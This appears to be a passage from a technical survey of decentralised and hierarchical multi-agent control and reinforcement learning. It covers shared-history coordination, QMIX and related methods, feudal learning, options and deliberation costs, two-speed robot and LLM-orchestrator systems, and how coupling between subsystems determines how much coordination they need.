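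They also solve a more realistic problem with two devices that send packets over one channel. Each device can hold one packet, and a new one arrives with probability 0.3 per step. A transmission fails if both devices transmit or if the channel is busy. A successful transmission adds 1 to the reward, every attempt reduces the reward, and each device learns one step late what the other did. A prescription here is a single bit that tells a device whether it may transmit if it has a packet. A device that had permission and did not transmit must have had no packet, so its silence is informative.

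When each attempt to transmit carries a penalty of 0.3, the device more likely to hold a packet gets the turn under the best strategy, but both devices stay quiet for one step after they find the channel busy. At a penalty of 0.4, they stay quiet for two steps. At 0.1, both sometimes try at once, since a collision wastes little.

### What the method assumes and how hard it is

The agents must all share one goal and use the same correct model of the world, including the probabilities. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) notes that this is usually not true in practice. The shared record must never lose anything, because the coordinator updates its belief from the complete record. The agents must also decide in advance what they will share and when, and update their private memories without using the shared record.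 In a system that runs indefinitely, those private memories must not keep growing.

Small changes to the model can break these conditions. Mahajan and Mannan's solution depends on packets arriving independently at the two devices. Without that assumption, their argument no longer shows that a device can discard its old observations, and they have no way to solve the problem over an unlimited time.

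Delay also makes the coordinator's choice much harder. If sharing takes s steps and each observation has two possible values, an agent can have 2^s private observation histories. With two actions, it has 2^(2^s) possible prescriptions, which is four at a delay of one step, 65,536 at four steps and about 4.3 billion at five. The machines with persistent jobs avoid this growth because only the current job matters, so they have four prescriptions each at any delay. Problems are often solvable only because they have this kind of structure.

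The decentralised problem provably has no general polynomial-time algorithm. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved the NEXP-completeness result mentioned earlier, which holds with as few as two agents, provided that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. A POMDP with one agent is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but probably much easier.

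The proof uses a puzzle that asks whether a given set of tiles can fill a large grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. The puzzle becomes a task for two agents. Each agent receives the coordinates of one square, bit by bit, and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The pair loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. A single controller that saw both squares could choose two tiles that fit, but two agents can guarantee that they never lose a point only if their policies contain a correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the task lasts about 40 steps, but the policies have to cover more than a million squares.

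Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem stays NEXP-complete for three or more agents even if their combined observations always reveal the full state, so hidden information about the world is not the only source of its hardness.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by planning only from the current belief instead of solving for every belief in advance. Each agent builds a search tree by simulating possible futures. All the agents start from the same shared history and draw the same random numbers, so they build identical trees and reach matching prescriptions without exchanging messages. The method needs a simulator but no explicit formulas, and it converges to the best team solution as the search continues. Its weak point is the shared history, because an agent that misses a message may search from a different starting point and choose a prescription that doesn't match the others'.

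### Learning the rules

Designers often lack a model they can solve, so they use a learning algorithm to find the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach for cooperating agents. Like a prescription, a trained policy maps what an agent observes to an action. Methods that take this approach differ in how they use central information during training.

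One group of methods uses a central critic, a network that estimates how good the agents' combined actions were. The critic's estimate, Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), can depend on the full state and every agent's action, while each policy depends only on its own agent's observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is legitimate because the agents do not use the critic after training. The critic also helps determine how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. The algorithm COMA does this by comparing an agent's action with the alternatives it could have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

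In the two-machine example, suppose both machines have jobs and both run, which earns 0.5. If machine 1 had waited, the pair would have earned 1. If machine 1 was equally likely to run or wait, its average is 0.75, so running scores −0.25 and becomes less likely. But machine 1 cannot distinguish this case from one in which machine 2 has no job and running earns 1, and training averages over both. Even if machine 2 runs whenever it has a job, running with a job adds 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so machine 1 should still learn to run whenever it has a job.

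Value factorisation builds the central estimate out of local ones. Each agent learns its own value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), based on its own history hᵢ, and a formula combines these into a team value. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up. *QMIX* (2018) introduced a more flexible combination:

Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Under the monotonicity condition, raising any agent's local value can never lower the team's value, Q_tot. If each agent picks the action with its own highest local value, the combined actions also have the highest team value, so the agents can maximise Q_tot without communicating.

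QMIX enforces the condition with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Other networks compute those weights from the full state s. As in ordinary Q-learning, training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and the target r + γ max Q_tot(next step). *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives the formula. After training, the designer discards the mixing network and keeps only the local values.

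*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) tested QMIX on StarCraft battles. QMIX performed better and learned faster than VDN, COMA and agents that learned independently, with considerable gains on the harder battles. The researchers created both the algorithm and the benchmark, although many others have since used them.

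The monotonicity condition also excludes some simple situations. When both machines have jobs, running is better for machine 1 if machine 2 waits (1 against 0), but waiting is better if machine 2 runs (1 against 0.5). A monotonic formula can't represent these payoffs, because it must rank the same action for machine 1 at least as high as the other whatever machine 2 does. If all four combinations count equally, the closest fit gives about 0.83 to every combination in which at least one machine runs, so it doesn't distinguish one machine running from both running.

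Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction can prevent QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse. A later method, QTRAN, can represent far more kinds of team value. But its exact version takes too much computation, and Rashid and colleagues found that the approximate version did poorly on complex tasks such as StarCraft.

Designers can also use imitation, as they do for delay, by training one central expert that sees everything and having local agents copy it. *CESMA* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2019) does this with an established method called DAgger. The expert labels the situations that the local agents reach, which may differ from those it would reach itself.

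If J is the expected total cost over T steps, the best local policies π̂ found in training satisfy

J(π̂) ≤ J(expert) + T·ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average rate of disagreement with the expert that any local policies could have achieved on the training data. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to T. If one wrong action adds at most 1 to the total, a disagreement rate of 2% over 100 steps adds at most 2, plus the constant.

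More training cannot always bring ε to zero. If two situations look the same to an agent but the expert acts differently in them, the agent must get one of them wrong. Suppose the expert for the two machines always chooses machine 1 when both have jobs. When machine 2 has a job, it should run half the time and wait the other half, but it cannot tell when to do which. "Run if you have a job" and "never run" each disagree with the expert in a quarter of all steps, so imitation gives no reason to prefer either, although the first earns 0.625 and the second 0.5. Imitation had the same weakness under delay, where the expert also saw more than the learner.

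Lin and colleagues report much smaller losses in their own tests. In one game, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. The expert scored −350 after about 50,000 episodes, and the local agents came within five points of that after another 7,000. MADDPG, a method with central critics, needed 80,000 to over 100,000 episodes to do as well. But each agent in this game could see all the others' positions and lacked only their speeds, so acting alone put it at little disadvantage.

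They also prove that messages can remove the loss if the messages distinguish every case in which the expert would act differently. In their experiments, a message arrived one step later. Over a slow link, it would arrive after the decision was over, and the two machines would still earn 0.625 instead of 0.75, whichever training method their designer had used.

### When conditions change

A fixed rule can fail when conditions differ from those its designer had in mind. If the two machines in the first example, with new jobs at every step, began to draw their jobs from the same customer, either both would have a job or neither would. Under "run if you have a job", the pair would then earn 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25, while letting only one machine run would earn 0.5. Neither machine could detect the change from its own jobs, because each would still get a job half the time.

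A supervisor that sees both machines' records can detect, even if late, that their jobs are not independent. If the jobs were independent, the two machines would match for 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts. A supervisor too slow to choose any single action can therefore still check whether the rules suit the conditions.

A designer who foresees the problem can include in the hidden state the possibility that the jobs come from one customer. The coordinator's belief will then shift as the records come in, and it can switch prescriptions without any redesign. This works only for possibilities that someone thought to include. A learned policy has a similar limit, because training gives no reliable guidance for conditions it didn't cover.

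For anything else, the supervisor has to collect new records from all the subsystems, correct the model or simulator, and solve or train again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that centralised training with decentralised execution still depends on central infrastructure during training, which may be impractical in fully distributed systems or where privacy matters. Subsystems that can run without central infrastructure may therefore still need it when their rules change. If an update takes a day, a subsystem that decides 100 times a second makes 8.64 million decisions under the old rule in the meantime.

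The subsystems also have to switch to a new rule at the same moment. Suppose again that jobs persist, and that both machines had a job in the last step. The old rule lets only machine 1 run, and the new one lets only machine 2 run. If machine 2 switches first, both machines are allowed to run and the pair earns 0.585 instead of 0.9. If machine 1 switches first, neither runs and the pair earns nothing. The supervisor can attach a starting time to the new rule, late enough for the slowest message to arrive. To be certain both machines have received the rule, the supervisor must also wait for their confirmations, so the starting time has to be at least a round trip away.

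## Setting goals at a slower pace than actions

A supervisor can redirect a subsystem without replacing its policy if that policy takes a goal as an input. The policy has the form πᵢ(hᵢ, g) = aᵢ, where hᵢ is the subsystem's own history and g is a subgoal, a target to pursue over several local decisions. For the delivery robot, g is a pair of coordinates. Changing g works like sending a new prescription, but the message is only a few numbers long, and the subsystem has already been trained to respond to subgoals. The supervisor still has to choose good subgoals, and the subsystem has to learn to reach them, often while the supervisor is also learning.

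### Feudal learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a chain of managers in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and only the lowest level acts on the world. Later work usually calls the upper level a manager and the lower one a worker.

Under a principle called reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for doing the task it set, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager is therefore rewarded for completing even a badly chosen task, and gets nothing if it fails its task but happens to achieve the manager's goal. This allows the lower levels to become competent before the system has ever reached its overall goal.

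The other principle, information hiding, limits what each level sees. A manager sees the world only at the level of detail of the tasks it sets. A sub-manager does not know what task its manager received, and the levels above do not know how the sub-manager did its work. A manager needs to know only whether the level below completed the task and how much effort it took.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a 32-by-32 maze with a hidden goal. Each level split its areas into four smaller ones. A manager could order a move to the neighbouring area in any of four directions, or a search within the current area. At first the feudal system found the goal more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, because it wasted many actions on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong place. Later it learned much faster. It also learned faster after the researchers moved the goal, because the lower levels already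 knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Each level has to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones. A manager's coarse view also hides some good routes, and at one square the trained system went north when south was better. A more serious problem is that two positions can look the same to a manager but lead to different results, which Dayan and Hinton warn can make the task insoluble for the upper levels.

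### Options and when to interrupt them

In the maze, a manager regains control only when the agent moves to a different area. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives a more general account of actions that last many steps, defining an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it ends on reaching state s. An option for docking with a battery charger might start wherever the robot can see the charger, steer towards it, and end when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. An option can also end after a fixed time.

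A supervisor can learn the value of an option o with a small change to Q-learning:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasted, r is the discounted reward it collected, and s′ is the state in which it ended. The supervisor needs only one report per option, whether it lasted five steps or 500.

Following every option to its end can waste time. Suppose the supervisor knows Q(s, o), the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s), the value of choosing again from s. Sutton and colleagues prove that switching whenever Q(s, o) < V(s) never lowers the value of any state, and raises it wherever such a switch may occur. If the agent interrupts once and then follows the old rules, nothing changes before the interruption, and from that point the agent expects V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). Applying the same argument to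 each later interruption gives the full result.

In one test, an agent crossed a plane using seven options, each leading to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it followed each option to the end and 474 when it could interrupt options and so cut corners. The best possible path took 425. In another test, an agent had to push a mass to a new position using two options, and interruption reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121. Without interruption, the mass had to nearly stop halfway.

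The theorem assumes that the agent compares the two values in its current state and switches at once. Suppose a robot on its way to a storeroom passes an open side door. From there, its planned route takes 60 more steps and the route through the door takes 40, so an order to use the door saves 20 steps if it arrives as the robot reaches the door. If the order arrives d steps later, the robot has to walk back d steps first, and the journey from the door takes 40 + 2d steps. A late order therefore helps only if d is below 10. At a delay of 50 steps, the robot turns round when it is ten steps from the storeroom and travels 140 steps instead of 60.

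A supervisor that predicted where the robot would be when the order arrived would not send it. The supervisor could also give the robot the values of Q and V beforehand, so that the robot can compare them itself at every step. Sutton and colleagues note that checking for a better option usually takes far less computation than working out the values. The supervisor then only has to tell the robot about reasons to switch that the robot cannot observe, such as a blocked corridor beyond the door.

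### How long to hold a subgoal

Frequent subgoals take up the supervisor's attention and the capacity of the link, while infrequent ones leave errors uncorrected. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose the best target drifts at random, with a variance of 1 per step. Each subgoal is D steps out of date when it takes effect, the subsystem holds it for n steps, and sending it costs the supervisor η. The average cost per step is then

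D + (n − 1)/2 + η/n

The first two terms are the average squared error, and the third is the penalty for sending subgoals. The total is lowest when n = √(2η). With D = 50 and η = 200, the best interval is 20 steps, which gives a total of 69.5 per step. Sending a new subgoal at every step would give 250, and sending one every 100 steps would give 101.5.

In this model the delay adds 50 to the cost whatever the supervisor does, so it does not affect the best interval. It can affect the best interval if the supervisor waits to see the result of one subgoal before choosing the next, because the interval then cannot be shorter than a round trip. Sending the next subgoal early avoids the wait, but the supervisor has to choose it without knowing how the last one turned out.

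Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, put a price on switching into the learning process itself. Following an option is free in their model, but each switch incurs a deliberation cost η. They meant this as the cost of computation, but it could equally represent a message or a moment of a person's attention. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), so the average cost per step is

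(1 − γκ)η

With γ = 0.99, an option that always ends after one step incurs a penalty of η per step. The penalty falls to about 0.11η when κ = 0.9 and 0.02η when κ = 0.99.

Training then maximises reward minus the cost of switches. This adds a margin to the interruption rule, so that learning makes an option more likely to end only where

Q(s, o) + η < V(s)

The robot at the side door would save 20 steps by switching, so a deliberation cost of 25 steps would keep it on its planned route.

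Harb and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games. Without a deliberation cost, the options soon began ending at every step, so the upper level chose continually. Adding the cost made options last much longer in the maze-like game Amidar, where they ended mostly at intersections, the places where the agent had a real choice. The table gives final scores for a version that counts only the immediate cost of each switch.

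| Cost per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate switching penalty helped in all four games, and a higher one did worse than the moderate one. The pattern is less consistent in a version that also counts future switches. In Hero, for example, that version scored 0 at a penalty of 0.005 and 13,835 at 0.01. Harb and colleagues report one score per setting and no measure of spread, so small differences mean little.

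A fixed cost is the same in every situation, although a robot can safely hold a subgoal for longer in an empty corridor than at a busy crossing. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) proposes learning a separate cost for each combination of state and option. An earlier method varied the cost with how long the option had been running, which assumes that duration alone determines when to switch.

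### Why a manager's data go stale

When both levels learn at once, the manager's environment in effect changes as the worker improves, so the manager's past experience becomes misleading. Suppose the manager asked the worker, an untrained robot, to move ten metres east, and the robot wandered three metres north and earned nothing. This record suggests that asking for ten metres east is useless. After some training the robot can do it easily, but the manager still has the old record.

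Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved that Q-learning still converges to the correct solution at every level of the hierarchy, with probability 1. Carvalho outlines the argument in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024). The manager's environment changes smoothly as the worker's policy changes, and Q-learning converges in an environment that eventually settles. Even so, a manager may waste a lot of experience before it converges.

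Dayan and Hinton dealt with the problem by letting a manager learn only from cases in which the levels below had done what it ordered. This excludes misleading records, but it also discards most of the data early in training.

HIRO, a method that Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the old records and changes the goals in them. For each stretch of recorded behaviour, it looks for the goal that would make today's worker most likely to act as the old worker did:

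g̃ = the g that maximises Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The sum runs over the steps for which the worker held the goal. HIRO tries only ten possible goals: the original one, the change in position that occurred, and eight random ones near that change. In the example, the record would probably become "asked for three metres north, moved three metres north, earned nothing", which remains true for the trained worker.

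Relabelling needs the worker's states and actions at every step, which information hiding keeps from the manager. This data can arrive late, because learning from it is not urgent, but it must still be sent over the link. The correction is also approximate, because if the current worker would not behave in the recorded way under any goal, even the best new label is wrong.

### One manager with several workers

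*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applies feudal learning to teams whose members act at the same time. In its main task, a "speaker" that cannot move sees which coloured landmark each "listener" should visit. The listeners can move but do not know their targets. The speaker acts as manager and assigns a landmark to a listener with each message. The listener's reward depends on its distance from the assigned landmark, even if the assignment is wrong, while the speaker's reward depends on the listeners' distance from the correct landmarks.

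Ahilan and Dayan first trained only the workers for 10,000 episodes, while an untrained manager set subgoals more or less at random. Both levels then learned together. Each episode lasted 25 steps, and the manager held each subgoal for eight steps. The two comparison methods, MADDPG, which uses central critics, and DDPG, in which each agent learns separately, gave all agents a shared reward. The table gives the average reward after 100,000 training episodes, and values closer to zero are better. The last column is for listeners that simply go to the middle of the landmarks.

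| Listeners, landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG | Go to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1, 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1, 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3, 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5, 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10, 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG did slightly better than the feudal team in the two easiest versions, and with three landmarks it converged in fewer than half as many episodes. The feudal team handled larger numbers of landmarks and listeners much better. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than a policy of going to the middle.

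Holding each subgoal for more than one step was essential. In the version with 12 landmarks, the feudal team did about as well as MADDPG when the manager could change its message at every step, and repeating each message once greatly improved the team's result. An untrained manager changes its subgoals constantly, so the worker never has time to reach one. Repeating messages did not help MADDPG.

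The comparison gave the feudal team one advantage, because Ahilan and Dayan told its workers in advance what each message meant, while the MADDPG agents had to work out a language as well as the task. The targets also stayed the same throughout each episode, so holding a subgoal had no drawback once the manager had chosen correctly. Long intervals would have hurt performance more if the targets had drifted.

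In a harder task, three workers had to cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys, without colliding. The manager could see which landmarks were targets, and the workers bore the collision penalties themselves. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and both comparison teams collided over four times as often as the feudal team. In a test with one distant target and two near ones, where one worker was faster than the others, the manager always sent the fastest worker to the distant target.

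A supervisor can also set limits instead of targets and let the subsystems settle the details. *Federated Control with Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a scheduling problem. Each agent had a private list of free times out of eight slots, and the agents had to choose times in a given order. A central controller, which did not need to see these lists, took the agents in pairs and gave each pair a window of permitted times to negotiate within.

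With two agents to schedule, this method worked as well as either negotiation without a controller or a controller whose agents could not negotiate. With four agents it did better than both, and with six it was the only method that earned any reward. The experiment also shows that the window matters, because early pairs that choose times too far apart leave no room for later pairs. Kumar and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

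### When the effects of a subgoal arrive late

A manager may reward or abandon a subgoal too soon if it has no accurate estimate of how long the subgoal takes to have its effect. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the result of each action arrives after its own random delay, and the agent isn't given these delays in advance.

The agent starts by carrying out the subgoals it can already achieve and recording what changes over the following steps. It uses these records to learn which events cause which, with a separate causal model for each possible delay. It then estimates how likely each delay is for each effect. If collecting wood makes a stick possible, the policy for sticks can use the policy for wood. Once the agent achieves a new subgoal in more than half of its attempts, it adds the subgoal to its list and looks for further effects.

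During training, the agent also receives a bonus for choosing subgoals that have a strong and predictable influence on what happens later. The measure is called empowerment:

empowerment = Σ p(τ) · I(S at time t + τ ; subgoal | state at time t)

Here p(τ) is the estimated probability that the delay is τ steps, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the chosen subgoal reduces uncertainty about the later outcome S.

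Zhao and colleagues tested their method on two tasks in a simplified version of Minecraft and two in a small grid world. To make iron, for example, the agent had to collect wood and stone, make sticks and an axe, mine ore and coal, and then smelt them. The maximum delay was four or eight steps. They compared their method with five other hierarchical methods, and helped several of these by building in a fixed delay or teaching them the subgoals in the right order.

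The method did best as delays became longer and less regular. On the iron task with short, fairly regular delays, it did slightly worse than CDHRL, an older causal method. In a task to obtain silver ore, the empowerment bonus raised the agent's success rate on the harder subgoals, from 83% to 99% for making a stone axe and from 93% to 99% for mining the ore.

The learned delays were less accurate than these success rates suggest. Zhao and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was below 0.5 for 14 of 20 combinations of effect and delay pattern, but reached 2.06 for silver ore at the highest level of randomness. A simplified version that considers only every fourth possible delay still performed well with a maximum delay of 24 steps.

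These delays are in the effects of actions, and each effect has its own pattern of delay. A slow link to a supervisor would instead usually delay every report from a subsystem by a similar amount. The method needs a short list of clearly defined facts, such as "has wood", and assumes that the agent can observe every relevant cause. It does not yet work from camera images.

### Two-speed systems in current use

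Several robot developers now put a slow level and a fast one in the same machine. In 2025 the humanoid robot maker Figure described a system called Helix. A large model trained on images and text interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while a much smaller network chooses actions 200 times a second. The small network makes 22 to 29 decisions for each update from the large model. NVIDIA reported rates of 10 and 120 times a second for its GR00T N1 model, or 12 actions per update.

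Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics (2025) runs its large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. The developers report a delay of about 250 milliseconds from observation to action, but say the robot can still act 50 times a second because each calculation produces a series of actions. At that rate, it carries out 12 or 13 actions before a new observation has any effect.

Figure trained Helix's small network on delayed output from the large one, to match the delay it would face in use. The large network sends the small one a list of numbers whose meaning the two learned together. The list can convey more than a named subgoal such as "pick up the cup", but a person cannot read it to check what the robot is trying to do.

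Systems built from language models have a similar structure. An orchestrator divides a question among several agents, each of which calls a language model, and combines their answers. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) trains an orchestrator called LAMaS to do this quickly. The time it takes depends on the critical path, the slowest chain of agents that must wait for one another. If two agents work side by side for 10 and 4 seconds, and a third then takes 3 seconds to combine their answers, the total is 13 seconds. Speeding up the 4-second agent would not shorten the total.

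Training therefore scales each agent's delay penalty by the longest path through that agent, divided by the total time. The ten-second agent gets the full penalty, and the four-second agent gets (4 + 3)/13, or 54% of it. A separate term gives accuracy more weight whenever accuracy falls below a set level.

The orchestrator plans all the work before any of it begins. As each agent finishes, a small controller decides whether the remaining work is worth doing, much as a termination condition determines when an option ends. Its only inputs are the question, the share of the work completed, and how closely the answers so far agree.

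The table gives Shi and colleagues' own results on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), one of programming problems (HumanEval) and one of general knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro). MaAS is an earlier trained orchestrator that accounts for cost but not time.

| Test | One direct answer | MaAS | LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.5% in 5.4 s | 93.4% in 48.1 s | 93.7% in 11.7 s |
| HumanEval | 84.7% in 10.2 s | 93.4% in 47.3 s | 95.4% in 21.0 s |
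| MATH | 50.6% in 10.2 s | 52.7% in 109.9 s | 53.3% in 28.4 s |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5% in 2.7 s | 65.4% in 49.1 s | 66.3% in 14.8 s |

Shi and colleagues report that LAMaS cut the time by 55.6% to 75.6% relative to MaAS, which was not always the fastest competing system. Compared with the fastest trained orchestrator on each test, the reduction was 53% to 68%. A single direct answer was always faster than LAMaS. All the systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the times are weak evidence about newer models.

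Adding a penalty for delay without the other parts of the method worked badly. Accuracy was 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points lower than with the full system, and answers were only 2% to 11% faster than with no penalty.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model (2026) to direct up to 100 sub-agents at once, and says this makes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. Shi and colleagues likewise left their language model unchanged. Fixed workers prevent the manager's data from going stale, but they never get better at the subtasks the manager gives them.

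### A subgoal met and a task made worse

A competent worker can harm the overall task by doing exactly what its manager asked. Suppose the supervisor tells the two hands carrying one tray to rise 40 centimetres, and each rises one centimetre per step. The glasses on the tray start to slide when one side is ten centimetres higher than the other. After five steps, the right hand jams. The left hand keeps rising, and the glasses slide at step 15. At step 40 the left hand reaches its target and receives its full reward. Even a supervisor that watched every step could not get a correction to the left hand before step 55.

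Reward hiding does not discourage this, because the left hand receives the same reward whether or not the glasses fall. More training only makes the hand better at reaching 40 centimetres.

One remedy is to give the worker a share of the team's reward. Suppose the left hand receives 1 for reaching the target, a spill lowers the team's reward by 5, and the left hand's own reward falls by w times that loss. Continuing after a jam then gives it 1 − 5w, while stopping gives it 0, so it should learn to stop when w is above 0.2. But this works only if it can detect the jam. If it can't, and the right hand jams in one lift out of ten, continuing gives it 1 − 0.5w on average. The left hand then continues through jams when w is below 2 and learns never to lift the tray when w is above 2.

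Shared rewards also make learning harder in large teams. When ten listeners share an average reward, each one's movements account for only a tenth of it, and the movements of the other nine make it hard to tell whether its own helped. This may partly explain why the shared-reward methods did so badly in Ahilan and Dayan's largest test.

The supervisor can instead set a more detailed subgoal, such as "rise 40 centimetres, but keep the two sides within five centimetres of each other". If the left hand can sense the tilt, it stops at step 10 and the glasses stay on the tray. Ahilan and Dayan did something similar when they made their workers bear the penalties for collisions. However, the worker has more to learn, because 40 possible heights and ten possible tilt limits make 400 subgoals. Someone also has to realise beforehand that tilting matters.

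Feedback from workers to the supervisor can help with problems nobody foresaw. The left hand could stop when its load changes unexpectedly and report that it cannot continue. If it does so at step 10, the report reaches the supervisor at step 35 and a new subgoal arrives no earlier than step 60, so the hand needs a safe way to wait for at least 50 steps. Holding still is safe with a tray, but a vehicle in traffic may have no safe way to wait. A worker that reports every small surprise also uses up the supervisor's attention, which subgoals were meant to save.

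A worker that knew the purpose of its subgoal could sometimes solve the problem without asking. Dayan and Hinton recognised that a sub-manager could sometimes do better if it knew the task set two levels above it. But if every level had to understand the whole task, each would face a problem as large as the original, and dividing the work would no longer make it easier.

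## How interaction between subsystems decides the need for coordination

Dividing a task among subsystems makes the task easier only if each subsystem can do its part without knowing much about the others. Two robot hands washing glasses at separate sinks can work indefinitely using only local information, but two hands carrying one tray can spill it within 15 steps. These cases differ in coupling, the degree to which one subsystem's actions change the outcomes of another's. A supervisor's delay does little harm at the sinks, where there is little to coordinate, but carrying the tray requires a lot of coordination that the supervisor has no time to provide.

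### When influence fades with distance

Many systems lie between these extremes, because each subsystem affects a few neighbours directly and the rest only through them. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies such a network. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses its action using only its own state and earns its own reward, and the team's reward is the average of these individual rewards. One of the paper's examples is a road network, where cars leaving one stretch join the queue on the next.

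Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total of agent i's own rewards when the whole network starts in state s and takes the combined action a. Now compare two starting situations that are identical for every agent within k links of agent i but may differ anywhere beyond. Influence decays exponentially if, for every such pair and any local policies,

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c·ρ^(k+1)

where c is a constant and ρ is below 1. Qu and colleagues prove that this always holds in their network when future rewards are discounted. A change crosses at most one link per step, so agents more than k links away cannot affect agent i before step k+1, and its rewards up to step k are the same in both situations. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the later ones can differ by at most

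r_max·(γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …) = r_max·γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ)

This is the same inequality with ρ = γ and c = r_max/(1 − γ).

The guarantee allows large errors unless each agent accounts for distant subsystems. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, Qᵢ cannot exceed 10, yet an agent that ignores everything beyond five links may misjudge it by as much as 5.3. To bring the error below 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, the agent must account for everything within 43 links. A subsystem that decides 100 times a second needs a γ much closer to 1 to give meaningful weight to rewards a second away, and with γ = 0.99 the same relative precision requires 458 links.

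Influence fades much faster if each agent's local state and action also settle into the same long-run pattern wherever the network starts. Qu and colleagues show that if the remaining difference shrinks by a factor μ at each step, ρ falls to γμ, with c = 2c′·r_max/(1 − γμ), where c′ sets the size of the initial difference. The table gives the largest possible error for γ = 0.9, μ = 0.5 and c′ = 1.

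| Links taken into account | Discounting alone | Discounting and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.0006 |

Forgetting is also what made observation delay nearly harmless in the scalar example with a = 0.9.

When influence fades with distance, an agent can estimate its value from its neighbourhood alone. For 100 agents in a row, each with two states and two actions, a complete table of values would need 4¹⁰⁰ entries, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, while a table for the five agents within two links needs 1,024. In a square grid, 13 agents lie within two links, which requires 67 million entries, and 61 lie within five, which requires about 5 × 10³⁶. The method therefore works in a grid only if influence fades within a link or two.

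Qu and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly estimates these shortened values and adjusts each agent's policy to match. The agents exchange information within k links during training but not afterwards, so a trained agent never has to wait for a message. The algorithm comes close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policies would help much, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ρ^(k+1). A stationary point can still be worse than the best local policies. The two machines in the earlier example were stuck at such a point when the one less likely to have a job held the right to run.

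The proof relies heavily on discounting. The follow-up paper, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020), drops discounting, so decay is no longer automatic. Its proof needs a further condition, under which a disturbance to one agent has less effect on agents farther away. The paper also finds decay in many randomly generated networks. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that fast forgetting can make the decay property useful even when the discount factor γ is large. Newer methods such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still build on this property.

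Distance between subsystems doesn't reduce the need for coordination when they are all close to each other. In Qu and colleagues' wireless example, two users are neighbours if they share an access point, and if both send to it at once, neither transmission gets through. A hundred users spread over many access points may form long chains of neighbours, but if they all share one access point, even the smallest neighbourhood contains everyone. The same is true of a hundred machines on one power supply.

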